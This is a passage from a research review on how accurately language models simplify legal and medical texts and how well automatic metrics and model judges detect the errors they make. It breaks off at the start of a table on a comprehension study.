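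A tenant or licensee who relies on a faulty simplification usually still has to follow the original text. The organisation that supplied the simplification may also be liable for the error. Beauchemin and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a tribunal found Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares.

### Explanations of Vietnamese law

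The most detailed count of legal errors covers Vietnamese law. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) selected 60 articles from the penal code, civil code and land law, favouring those with many exceptions, abstract terms or several steps of reasoning. Four models, all from 2024 or earlier, explained each article twice in simple terms with a practical example, producing 480 responses.

Five law students rated the responses for legal accuracy, and 253 people without legal training rated them for readability. The consistency score measured how similar a model's two responses to the same article were. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 5.

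| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.71 | 4.78 | 3.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.65 | 4.41 | 3.94 |
| Grok-1 | 4.39 | 4.93 | 4.28 |
| GPT-4o | 3.78 | 4.55 | 3.49 |

The students also labelled errors using nine categories that Le had refined with legal experts. Two students labelled each response independently, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.72), and the group then settled any differences.

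| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a core condition, right or duty | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| Omits an exception or limit | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 85 |
| Invents information or a legal consequence | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 | 71 |
| Misinterprets a legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
| Oversimplifies and loses a critical nuance | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 73 |
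| Leaves out information from a referenced article | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts itself | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Gives an irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 57 |
| Draws the wrong legal conclusion in an example | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 110 |
| **Total** | **168** | **196** | **141** | **89** | **594** |

Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score but also the most errors, about 1.6 per response. Le concludes that the high score hid subtle but critical reasoning errors, because the model handled the simpler parts of an article well but failed on the hardest parts. For example, it repeatedly had trouble with the distinction between types of invalid civil transaction.

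An overall rating can hide errors, but Grok-1's accuracy score is hard to reconcile with its error counts. It never omitted a core element or misinterpreted a term, yet the same students gave it a lower accuracy score than Claude 3 Opus. The counts don't record how serious each error was, so they can't show which model was safest. The scores give little support to the trade-off Le sees between readability and accuracy, since GPT-4o was the least accurate model and only the third most readable.

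The count of missing exceptions is the most useful result for simplification. The models differed widely on most other errors, but each omitted an exception or limit about 20 times in 120 responses. Even Grok-1 did so 21 times. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary articles, since Le deliberately chose complex ones.

The zero errors recorded for referenced articles are weak evidence that there were none, because the models received only the article they had to explain, and a student who didn't look up the other article could not have noticed what was missing. The 167 errors in examples matter less for simplification, since most simplifications don't include an example, but they support Le's conclusion that the models were better at rewording a law than at applying it.

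### Official information in plain German and Dutch

German public authorities must explain official notices and forms in Easy Language, a strictly simplified form of German, if a person with an intellectual or psychological disability asks them to. Deilen, Hernández Garrido and colleagues (2023), in *Using ChatGPT as a CAT tool in Easy Language translation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could do this. In April 2023 they had the model rewrite 20 texts from the websites of public authorities, on topics such as parental leave and criminal record certificates.

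They tried two sets of prompts. One asked for Easy Language and then asked twice for an easier text. The other asked the model to leave out unimportant information, then simplify the sentences, and finally explain difficult words. Two people independently checked each result.

| | Source texts | Repeated requests for easier text | Step-by-step prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length in tokens | 8,919 | 2,707 | 5,950 |
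| Readability (0–20, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 15.3 | 9.5 |
| Texts with at least one incorrect statement | n/a | 80% | 45% |

In total, 25 of the 40 rewrites contained an incorrect statement. The repeated requests produced more readable German but removed about 70% of the text and led to more errors. Neither method reached an average of 18, the benchmark for Easy Language.

Under one source text, a person under 18 could apply, and their legal representative could also apply. GPT-3.5 changed "also" to "only", so the simplified version excluded the young person. A 17-year-old who read it might wait for a parent or give up, despite having the right to apply alone.

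Newer models may do better. Hanhart (2025), in *Translating Legal Texts to B1 Dutch Language Level*, found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 largely preserved the meaning of Dutch legal summaries, with occasional shortcomings. Legal and linguistic experts reviewed the results. However, the sources were already summaries, so they were probably easier to simplify than a contract or statute.

*Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in German Plain Language Texts* (Ahrens, Deilen and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.67 accuracy errors per 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT-4o's rewrites of German health texts and 9.42 in those of SUMM AI, a specialised tool. ChatGPT's texts were about a third as long as SUMM AI's, so the difference per text is smaller, at very roughly 19 errors compared with 12. These totals include missing explanations as well as false statements. Some instructions also lost their force, as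 a legal duty does when "shall" becomes "can". For example, advice to keep a hot brew away from children became "Children should not do this alone."

### Court decisions

In *LinguagemSimples*, Sansão and Leles (2026) compared sixteen methods, most using models from 2026, on Brazilian court decisions. Seven language models, with up to three kinds of prompt each, simplified 100 Supreme Court decisions on consumer, family and social security law. GPT-5.4 Mini then checked all 1,500 results for five kinds of error.

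It found hallucinations in 7% of GPT-5.4's texts and in 49% of those that Qwen 2.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model, wrote from a prompt with worked examples. Loss of nuance was the most common error for every method. The model that judged the texts was also one of the models tested, and it comes from the same company as the model with the fewest hallucinations, so the true gap may be smaller.

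BERTScore, the automatic measure of similarity in meaning, ranked the two sets of texts in the opposite order, with Qwen's at 0.726 and GPT-5.4's at 0.713. If the judge was even roughly right, a high similarity score is poor evidence that a simplified decision is accurate.

Researchers nevertheless rely on similarity scores to build and test legal simplifiers. *LegalSim-PT* (Scalercio, Finatto and Paes, 2026) used a small Qwen model to create a dataset of 966,344 pairs of Portuguese legal documents, keeping only pairs that passed automatic tests for similarity, readability and vocabulary. The average document shrank from 628 words to 204. Three volunteers, one of them a law graduate, checked a sample of 40 documents. *Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also used automatic measures to evaluate models on more than 6,000 pairs of legal passages.

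### Rules that are in another document

A legal text often depends on rules that it mentions but doesn't repeat. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineering association, and asked whether IEEE would erase a user's data on request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. GPT-4o said yes and explained how to make the request, but did not mention that the law has exceptions, such as when an organisation needs the data for a legal claim.

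The policy states only that IEEE complies with the GDPR, so a simplification could leave out the exceptions and still be faithful to it. GPT-4o could apparently have supplied them, because it included them when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question.

In another answer, GPT-4o contradicted the policy by telling the user that unsubscribing from messages would opt them out of data collection. The policy lets users edit their personal data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't offer a way to opt out of data collection. Dewri also warns that models may change "might" to "must" or omit exceptions, which can make a user's rights seem stronger than they are. The article illustrates these errors with a few questions and answers but does not measure how often they occur.

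Combining rules from many statutes is harder still. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested models on comparing unemployment insurance law across 50 US states, a task that takes the Department of Labor six months. The models were useful for preliminary research but far less accurate than promoters of automatic simplification had promised. The aim was to streamline the law itself rather than explain it to the public.

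### Measuring whether legal meaning survives

Beauchemin and colleagues developed JUDGEBERT because general measures of meaning don't account for legal effect. They define legal meaning by whether a text conveys "the legal details and exceptions" without misrepresenting the law.

In one study, GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 difficult French passages from Quebec car and home insurance forms. One passage cancelled an exclusion "under the following conditions", which the model changed to "under certain conditions". Readers can no longer tell from the new wording where to find the conditions.

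Five law students scored the simplifications from 1 to 10. They first decided whether each text was accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or completely wrong (1). They then started from the top of that category's range and subtracted a point for each invention, omission, factual mismatch or inconsistent use of a term.

The students barely agreed on the scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10), and two of them were much stricter than the others. They also saw each passage without the rest of the contract, so they could not look up its definitions. Beauchemin and colleagues consider some disagreement normal in law and note that only arguing the case in court would fully test legal meaning.

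JUDGEBERT is a small French language model that the researchers trained to predict the students' average score. The table compares it with general measures on about 90 passages left out of its training data.

| Measure | Correlation with students' average | Share of scores higher than the students' |
|---|---|---|
| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | 0% |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 82% |
| LENS | 0.38 | 30% |
| MeaningBERT | 0.17 | 82% |
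| QuestEval | −0.05 | 28% |

JUDGEBERT did best, but the comparison favoured it because it was trained on the same students' scores for similar insurance passages, while the other measures in the table were designed for English. It also never gave a higher score than the students did. Beauchemin and colleagues prefer a strict measure to a lenient one, but a well-calibrated measure would be too high about as often as too low.

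The researchers also ran two basic checks. Identical sentences should score at least 99%, and unrelated sentences should score no more than 1%. JUDGEBERT failed both until the researchers added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to its data. The new version passed both, and its correlation rose to 0.97. This is weak evidence of how well it scores simplifications, because the test now included many of these easy pairs, and BERTScore's correlation also rose, to 0.94, on the same test. BERTScore and all the other general measures still failed the check on unrelated sentences.

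## Automatic metrics for detecting errors

Expert checks of simplified text are slow and expensive, so researchers often score it with a program instead. Most of these metrics are general, and few were designed with simplification in mind. JUDGEBERT is unusual because it was built for one kind of text, French insurance contracts. The table lists the main types of metric, roughly from weakest to strongest.

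| Metric | What it compares | What it computes | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | Output, source and human rewrites | Overlap in the words kept, added and deleted | Any error that changes few words |
| ROUGE | Output and human rewrites | Share of words in common | Any error that changes few words |
| BERTScore | Output and a human rewrite or the source | Similarity of the closest-matching words | Substitutions |
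| SummaC, AlignScore | Output and source | Probability that the source supports each sentence | Omissions |
| QAFactEval | Output and source | Whether the source gives the same answers to questions | Omissions, lost qualifiers |
| Model judge | Output and source | A rating, in response to a prompt | Varies with the model and the prompt |

### Counting shared words

SARI, the standard score for simplification, compares the output with both the source and one or more human rewrites. It breaks the texts into sequences of one to four words and calculates three scores:

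- **Kept:** do the output and the human rewrites keep the same sequences from the source?
- **Added:** do the new sequences in the output also appear in a human rewrite?
- **Deleted:** did the human writers also remove the sequences that the output removes?

The final score is the average of the three. ROUGE is simpler and ignores the source. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the output shares with a human rewrite, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both.

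To see what these scores miss, suppose an expert simplifies the invented sentence about the diabetes drug by changing only "placebo":

> In adults with type two diabetes, the drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks compared with a dummy pill.

The table shows scores for four possible outputs, each compared with the expert's version. The first three differ from the expert's version only in the words shown. For simplicity, the SARI calculation uses single words, counts each distinct word once and treats "reduce" and "reduces" as the same word. Deletions are scored on precision alone, as in the original formula.

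| Output | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the drug slightly reduces pain" | No | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| "the drug will slightly reduce pain" | No | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| "the drug might slightly reduce pain" | Yes | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| "For adults who have type two diabetes, the medicine might ease pain a little at twelve weeks compared with an inactive tablet." | Yes | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The version that omits "may" gets the highest scores, and the faithful paraphrase gets by far the lowest. "Might" and "will" score the same because neither is in the expert's version. SARI falls from a perfect 1 to 0.82 when "may" is omitted, but it falls further when "may" is replaced with the harmless "might". In a longer text, omitting the word barely changes the score. A 344-word rewrite that matched the expert's except for one missing word would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.9985.

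SARI can also penalize missing content too lightly. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes two of the team's entries in a shared task on simplifying Cochrane reviews. One rewrote single sentences and scored 47.43 out of 100. The other rewrote whole abstracts, cutting them to 28% of their original length, and still scored 43.96, though the paper describes the resulting texts as too short to preserve the facts.

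### BERTScore

BERTScore penalizes synonyms less. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. It then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. Replacing "drug" with "medicine" therefore gets most of the credit that an exact match would.

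The averaging still hides small errors. Suppose the output lacks only "may", the closest remaining word has a similarity of 0.6, and the other 19 words in the expert's version match perfectly. The average similarity for the expert's words is then (19 + 0.6) / 20 = 0.98. Replacing "may" with "will" could lower the average even less, because the two words appear in similar contexts.

Length also affects scores. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested whether summarization metrics responded correctly to controlled changes in summaries. As the prose became longer, BERTScore and all the word-overlap metrics fell at every step (a rank correlation of −1.0). This is a problem for simplification, where a good writer may need extra words to define a term or split a sentence. The overlap metrics responded correctly to added sentences on unrelated topics, but the metrics that researchers often recommend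 as more sensitive to content were the least reliable at detecting them.

### How well similarity scores match human judgements

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the insertions, deletions and substitutions that their annotators had marked. SARI correlated only weakly with the errors, and the direction of the correlation depended on the system and the test set. BERTScore and other similarity measures detected deletions quite well, insertions moderately well and substitutions very poorly. This may be because a deletion usually removes many words, while a substitution can reverse a finding by changing only one.

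In the 2023 PLABA task, experts wrote four versions of every test abstract, which should have made the automatic scores better at accounting for different valid wordings. Ondov and colleagues still found that scores based on word sequences generally correlated poorly with experts' ratings of simplicity and accuracy. SARI and SAMSA, the two designed specifically for simplification, did worst. BERTScore correlated much better with both ratings, consistent with an earlier study.

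Automatic metrics and expert ratings can rank the same system very differently. The system that experts rated best overall in both rounds came 13th of 16 on both SARI and ROUGE-L. It was based on GPT-3.5 and was not trained on PLABA's human rewrites, so its wording was less likely to match theirs. In 2024, one team described its own entry as having a "high sari score but mediocre quality sentences", and the raters agreed that the quality was mediocre.

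Two versions of the SARI software can also give very different results. A Llama-based entry scored 38.38 with the original code, ranking tenth, and 50.89 with a popular alternative, ranking first. Ondov and colleagues used the original for their official results because, as far as they knew, only that version had been shown to agree with human judgements. After seeing how poorly the scores performed, they stopped paying for human rewrites in 2024 and spent the money on more expert ratings.

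### Entailment metrics

Entailment metrics don't need a human rewrite. They use a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another, and apply it to the source and the output. SummaC splits both texts into sentences, scores the pairs and combines the results. AlignScore divides the source into larger chunks and uses the best match for each output sentence:

AlignScore = average over output sentences of (highest probability that any chunk of the source supports the sentence)

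An entailment-based metric can accept a paraphrase that shares few words with the source. In principle, it can also detect a dropped "may", because "the drug may reduce pain" does not entail "the drug reduces pain". In practice, detection depends on whether the underlying model is sensitive to the word "may".

DAE (dependency-arc entailment) makes a finer comparison by breaking the output sentence into grammatical links, such as the one between "drug" and "reduces", and estimating whether the source supports each link. It can miss a dropped word because it checks only the links in the output. If "the drug may reduce pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain", no link contains "may", and the links from "drug" to "reduces" and from "reduces" to "pain" look much like those in the source.

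Like any check for unsupported claims, entailment metrics also miss omissions and penalise correct definitions that the source lacks.

In the 2022 tests by Devaraj and colleagues, DAE correlated at about 0.28 with substitutions, better than any of the similarity measures. Its correlations with insertions and deletions were only about 0.11 and 0.22. FactCC, a model trained on artificially created errors, reached 0.31 for insertions, 0.42 for deletions and 0.17 for substitutions. A simple count of shared words did better than either metric on insertions and deletions.

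The researchers also trained their own detectors on 1,004 newly annotated examples, adding 10,000 artificial ones for insertions and substitutions. The F1 score was 52.1 out of 100 for severe deletions, 30.4 for severe insertions and 9.5 for severe substitutions. Severe substitutions were rare in the annotated data, which may help explain the low score, but the similarity measures also detected deletions best and substitutions, which change meaning in the fewest words, worst.

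### Question-answering metrics

QAFactEval uses questions to check a simplified text against its source. One model selects phrases from the simplified text, another writes a question for each phrase, and a third answers the questions using only the source. If the answers match the selected phrases, the text gets a high score.

Suppose "The drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks" is simplified to "The drug slightly reduces pain at twelve weeks." A program might choose "pain" as an answer and produce the question "What does the drug slightly reduce at twelve weeks?" The answer in the source is also "pain", so the simplified sentence passes even though "may" is missing. The phrases chosen as answers are usually names, things or quantities, and a question whose answer is "may" would be very unusual.

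Metrics that generate questions from the simplified text can't detect omissions. QuestEval instead generates questions from the source and tests whether the simplified text answers them. This penalises unimportant omissions as well as serious ones, unless the questions happen to concern what readers need. QuestEval also scores answers by shared words, which is a problem when a simplification replaces "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack".

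### Model judges and the FactPICO test

A model judge receives the source, the simplified text and instructions for rating it. Unlike the other methods, it can apply almost any criterion a person can put into words, including whether an omission matters to patients. But its rating may be wrong for reasons that are hard to predict.

For FactPICO, Joseph and colleagues gave four language models much the same instructions as the medical students who had rated the 345 trial summaries. They also tested a two-step version in which GPT-4 first extracted the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and results from both texts, then compared what it had extracted. The table shows how well each method agreed with the students on individual summaries, and the average score it gave each model's summaries. The methods use different scales, so only the order within each row matters.

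| Method | Kendall's tau | Alpaca's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Llama-2's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | n/a | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.475 | 3.608 | 3.528 | 3.152 |
| GPT-4 in two steps | 0.474 | 3.277 | 2.891 | 2.614 |
| QuestEval | 0.290 | 0.547 | 0.415 | 0.412 |
| QAFactEval | 0.289 | 3.680 | 1.976 | 1.894 |
| AlignScore | 0.244 | 0.884 | 0.683 | 0.610 |
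| DAE | 0.152 | 0.654 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Alpaca as judge | 0.081 | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.920 |
| Llama-2 as judge | 0.055 | 3.375 | 3.225 | 3.128 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.047 | 3.619 | 3.297 | 3.447 |

Kendall's tau measures whether two raters put texts in the same order. Take every possible pair of summaries, and count the pairs that the metric and the students put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties:

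tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four summaries make six pairs. If the metric gets five right and one wrong, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A perfect metric scores 1, and random guesses average 0.

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.475 means that GPT-4 agreed with the students on about 74% of pairs, compared with about 64% for QAFactEval, 58% for DAE and 50% for random guessing. Because many summaries had equal ratings, Joseph and colleagues used a version of tau that adjusts for ties. They also calculated an accuracy score that gives credit for predicting ties, which was 67.6% for GPT-4, 61.1% for QAFactEval and 54.5% for DAE.

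GPT-4's overall agreement of 0.475 was calculated after averaging the ratings for the five parts of the trial. Its agreement on each part was lower, from 0.223 for the intervention to 0.405 for the results. GPT-4 would therefore be less useful than the overall figure suggests to a publisher checking whether a particular summary describes the comparison group correctly.

### Why a metric can rank systems but fail on single texts

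Most of the methods in the table put the three models in the same order as the students did. Even Llama-2 got the order right as a judge, though its ratings of individual summaries were almost unrelated to the students'. (Llama-2 had trouble following the instructions, so the researchers had to reverse its scale.)

Averaging explains part of this. If a judge's ratings of individual summaries are typically off by one point at random, its average over 115 summaries would typically be off by about 1 / √115 = 0.09 points. That is smaller than the 0.20-point gap between the students' averages for Alpaca and GPT-4, so the judge could rank the models correctly while misjudging many of their summaries. Luck could also play a part, since a random guess at the order of three models has a one in six chance of being right.

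A metric may also rank systems correctly for the wrong reason. Alpaca mostly copied from the abstracts, and metrics that compare texts tend to give copied text higher scores. The students scored Alpaca's summaries only 6% higher than GPT-4's, but QAFactEval scored them 86% higher. If the most accurate system had reworded heavily, this bias could have put it last. A correct ranking of systems is therefore a poor reason to rely on a metric when deciding whether to approve a leaflet.

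GPT-4 often gave inaccurate summaries high ratings, which is dangerous if a hospital uses the ratings to decide what to release. QuestEval tended to rate good summaries too low, which would waste reviewers' time but is safer. Extracting the parts of the trial first made GPT-4's ratings track the students' ratings more evenly.

In a small sample of the judges' explanations, Mistral most often discussed the abstract instead of the summary it was supposed to rate, and Llama-2 wrote long explanations that ended in the wrong conclusion. GPT-4's explanations mostly made sense, but some overlooked critical errors. GPT-4 showed no sign of favouring its own summaries, since it scored Alpaca's higher.

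GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges probably do better. In *ReLay*, GPT-5.2 mostly agreed with the medical annotators, though it had the easier task of checking one claim at a time. Newer judges also seem less sensitive to length. In *Information Satisfaction*, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) was among the few methods whose relevance and consistency ratings didn't change with summary length, while BERTScore and the overlap metrics all failed that test.

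### PlainQAFact

None of the metrics so far can tell a correct explanation from an invented one, because the source contains neither. You and Guo designed PlainQAFact (2025) to solve this problem for medical summaries. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model classifies each sentence as a simplification of the source or an added explanation.
2. For explanations, a search program retrieves relevant passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
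3. Llama 3.1 selects key phrases from the sentence, and a second model writes a question for each phrase. A filter removes questions that the summary can't answer.
4. Another model answers the questions, using the abstract alone for simplifications and the abstract plus the retrieved passages for explanations.
5. BERTScore compares these answers with the original phrases, and the program averages the results.

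The overall score weights the two kinds of sentence by number:

PlainQAFact = (s × n_s + e × n_e) / (n_s + n_e)

Here s is the average score of the simplified sentences and n_s is how many there are, while e and n_e are the same for explanations. Suppose a summary has six simplified sentences with an average of 0.8 and four explanations with an average of 0.5:

(0.8 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) / (6 + 4) = 6.8 / 10 = 0.68

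The four explanations might have scored 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, with the 0.1 for a sentence that gives a dangerous definition of a drug. Raising that sentence's score to 0.7 by correcting it would increase the summary's average only from 0.68 to 0.74. A summary with no dangerous sentence but slightly weaker matches throughout could also average 0.68. The lowest sentence score is therefore more useful for safety than the average, and a reviewer can check the question and answers behind it.

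#### How well it separates true summaries from false ones

You and Guo tested the metrics on three sets of summaries. The first was PlainFact, which draws on CELLS, a larger collection of expert lay summaries. The second was another 200 summaries from CELLS. They added a false version of each summary in these two sets. The third set, FareBio, contains seven language models' summaries of 25 scientific articles.

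The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Method | PlainFact | CELLS | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2% | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 93.8% | 66.1% |
| QAFactEval | 96.4% | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| AlignScore | 92.5% | 89.6% | 81.0% |
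| Llama 3.1 as judge | 85.3% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| SummaC | 74.1% | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| QuestEval | 70.1% | 66.4% | 86.4% |
| DAE | 51.7% | 55.0% | 53.4% |

PlainQAFact did no better than QAFactEval on whole summaries, although QAFactEval cannot look up outside information. On text made up only of explanations, PlainQAFact had an AUC of 83.3%, about four points above QAFactEval, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). GPT-4o reached 88.7% on the same texts.

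Adding retrieved passages from textbooks and StatPearls to the abstract raised PlainQAFact's AUC from 72.7% to 81.0% on sentences that the classifier had labelled as explanations. Across five runs, GPT-4o's results had a standard deviation of 6.0 on PlainFact and 17.0 on FareBio, compared with 0.2 or less for PlainQAFact.

The high scores on PlainFact and CELLS are probably too optimistic. GPT-4o made the false summaries, and You and Guo acknowledge that its changes may have left detectable traces that real errors lack. This could especially favour GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o also altered every sentence, which makes the false summaries easy to detect with a metric that averages over sentences, but a real summary is more likely to have one false sentence in ten. The researchers also trained PlainQAFact's classifier on sentences from PlainFact, which makes CELLS the fairer test.

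FareBio contains errors that models made on their own, and PlainQAFact did worse there than every method except DAE. The metric had real problems, but the data may also partly explain the result. There were only 33 false summaries compared with 174 true ones, which leaves wide uncertainty (a 99% confidence interval of 48.8% to 82.1% for PlainQAFact). You and Guo also found labels that were plainly wrong, such as a sentence marked false that restated the source correctly.

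#### Where PlainQAFact goes wrong

One summary in FareBio gave the end of a range as "0", a number that wasn't in the source. The program chose "physicians" as the phrase to check and found the same word in the source, so it didn't detect the error. Wrong numbers often go undetected in this way, which is a serious weakness for text about doses and risks.

True explanations can also fail automatic checks. A summary described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square for the skin. PlainQAFact generated a question about what kind of square it was, retrieved a passage about skin-graft dressings, and answered "a gauze strip". In another case, the summary mentioned methods to prevent pregnancy, but the program's answer from the abstract was "cycle control".

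Some matches are also loose. For a sentence about limiting sugar-sweetened drinks in schools, the program answered "nutrient-poor or high-sugar goods", and the sentence passed. This match is reasonable, but a program that accepts a broader category may also miss an overgeneralization.

### Testing metrics with planted errors

Real errors are hard to collect and experts disagree about them, so researchers often test metrics on errors they insert themselves. *APPLS* (2023) did this for plain language summaries. It introduces faults in informativeness, simplification, coherence and faithfulness to see whether a metric's score changes in response to each.

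One method tests faithfulness metrics by replacing the name of a disease or virus with a related but different one from a medical vocabulary. It looks for replacements that contradict the original sentence but still read naturally. This is a harder test than inserting random words because the result looks like something a model might write.

You and Guo, who built on this work, reported that question-answering metrics detected such faults better than other automatic metrics. Language models prompted to rate the summaries were not very sensitive to the faults. Existing metrics could check content from the source but not information the writer had added. When You and Guo replaced GPT-4o's false sentences with ones made by the disease-swapping method, PlainQAFact scored best of the automatic metrics on CELLS, so its results there don't depend entirely on GPT-4o's style of error.

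*Beyond Scores* (2026) extends the method to study what happens inside a model judge. It reduces more than 35 kinds of error from earlier tests to eight, changes a fixed number of tokens in each text and records their positions so that researchers can trace how the judge processes them. The method suits errors such as a lost or altered qualifier, but it leaves out changes of style and any error spread over a long passage.

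A useful metric must also give stable scores when a text's wording changes but its meaning does not. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests this for six metrics that need no human reference. It changes a summary's vocabulary, structure or style, uses an entailment model to check that the meaning is the same, and compares the scores before and after. Simplification involves extensive rewording of this kind, so a metric whose score drops whenever the words change will underrate the best simplifiers.

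With either approach, someone has to decide which errors to plant, and the easiest ones to produce, such as swapped names and changed numbers, may not be the ones that current models make most often. An overgeneralized conclusion is harder to plant because deciding when a claim has become too broad takes judgement.

### Error detection at CLEF SimpleText

The SimpleText shared task tests detectors on output from real simplification systems. In 2025, teams had to label sentences as "spurious" or not in one part and identify the 14 kinds of error in another. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* reports results for one team, which combined several detectors. The table shows how each detector did on spurious sentences when given the source.

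| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of all detectors | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on the task's data | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 as judge | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Entailment model | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The F1 score of 0.95 is no better than a program would get by labelling every test sentence spurious. Since 89.8% of the sentences had that label, such a program would have a precision of 0.898 and a recall of 1. The AUC of 0.68 is more informative, and it shows only a modest ability to tell spurious sentences from the rest.

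The trained classifier did equally well without the source. Vendeville and colleagues, who organised the task, take results like this as a sign that automatic detection is promising even when the source isn't available. But the classifier may just have learned what spurious sentences in this collection tend to look like. Some begin with chatbot phrases such as "Here's the simplified sentence", which anyone can recognize without the source, whereas a fluent false claim about a trial has no such marker.

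The labels were also crude, because ordinary rewording could make a sentence count as spurious. The entailment model may have scored poorly partly because it accepted such faithful paraphrases.

Identifying the kind of error was much harder. The test used the 2,659 human-labelled sentences, and the team's best detector combined a trained classifier with Llama 3.3.

| Category | F1 |
|---|---|
| No error | 0.763 |
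| Simplification error | 0.374 |
| Alignment error | 0.354 |
| Information error | 0.301 |
| Fluency error | 0.283 |

The training data probably contributed to the low scores. The organisers created 42,392 training sentences by using algorithms and language models to insert errors into good simplifications, while the test sentences contained errors that systems made when simplifying text. The human labels also limited the scores. Five annotators agreed on information errors hardly more than chance would predict, so no detector could match their labels consistently. Vendeville and colleagues conclude that detailed classification still needs human experts.

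The *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)* kept a task on identifying hallucinations but replaced the 14 errors with five kinds of unwanted generation. The team AIIR Lab had the best detector, and Writerslogic came second.

| Measure | AIIR Lab | Writerslogic |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting documents with an error (macro F1) | 0.820 | 0.808 |
| Naming the kind of error (accuracy) | 0.827 | 0.804 |

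Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for documents with and without errors, so a program can't score well by giving every document the same label. That makes these results more convincing than the 0.95 from 2025, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The accuracy figures are easier to inflate because most sentences had no error.

Writerslogic further trained an entailment model on 350,000 pairs of source and output sentences. The extra training made a large difference; the entailment model in the 2025 test, which had none, barely beat chance. But Writerslogic's score for detecting documents fell from 0.922 on the development data to 0.808 on the final test, and a simpler system's score fell from 0.865 to 0.698. A hospital that has tested a detector on one set of reports should expect it to do worse on the next.

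In the simpler system, the most informative feature was the share of words in a sentence that didn't appear in the source. This works for leaked instructions, repetition and invented passages, which make up most of the 2026 task, but not for an error like "The drug reduces pain", where only the verb ending is new.

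## What readers understand from simplified text

Automatic metrics compare one text with another, so they can't show what a reader understands. A faithful text can still be misunderstood. "The drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks compared with placebo" keeps the comparison, but it means little to someone who doesn't know what a placebo is. *ReLay* cites research in which lay readers misinterpreted a model's medical advice that experts had judged accurate. "The drug reduces pain" is easy to understand, but it would give readers a false idea of the trial.

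*Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification* (2024) also distinguishes how well people understand a text from how well they believe they understand it. A patient who confidently misreads a scan report may worry too much or too little.

If the answer key for a comprehension test is based on the simplified text, a reader who accepts a false statement in that text gets full marks, and the test misses the error. If the key is based on the source, errors and omissions lower the score, but clearer wording raises it, and the total doesn't separate the two effects. On a 100-question test, a gain of four points could mean that four questions became easier and none became harder, or that ten became easier and six became harder.

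### Google's randomized study

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* reports a study with 4,563 participants, though the total in its tables is 4,813, which matches the reported 49,582 answers. Each participant read short texts on one of six subjects, and the researchers screened out anyone with a background in that subject. Gemini 1.5 Flash had simplified the 31 texts, with instructions to lose as little information as possible. The people who wrote the questions worked from the source texts and had not seen the simplified versions.

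The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups, which differed in whether people saw the original text, the simplified text or both, and whether they could look back at the text while answering. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each, so guessing would score 20% on average.

Among people who could look back at the text, those with the original answered 44.3% of questions correctly and those with the simplified version answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Scores were up to about nine points lower when people could not look back, but the gain from simplification was about the same. The researchers suspect that paid survey participants hurried, which would lower scores in every group.

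Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from −2 to 2. Simplification raised the average by 0.24.

| Subject | Change in correct answers (points) | Significant rise in confidence? |
|---|---|---|
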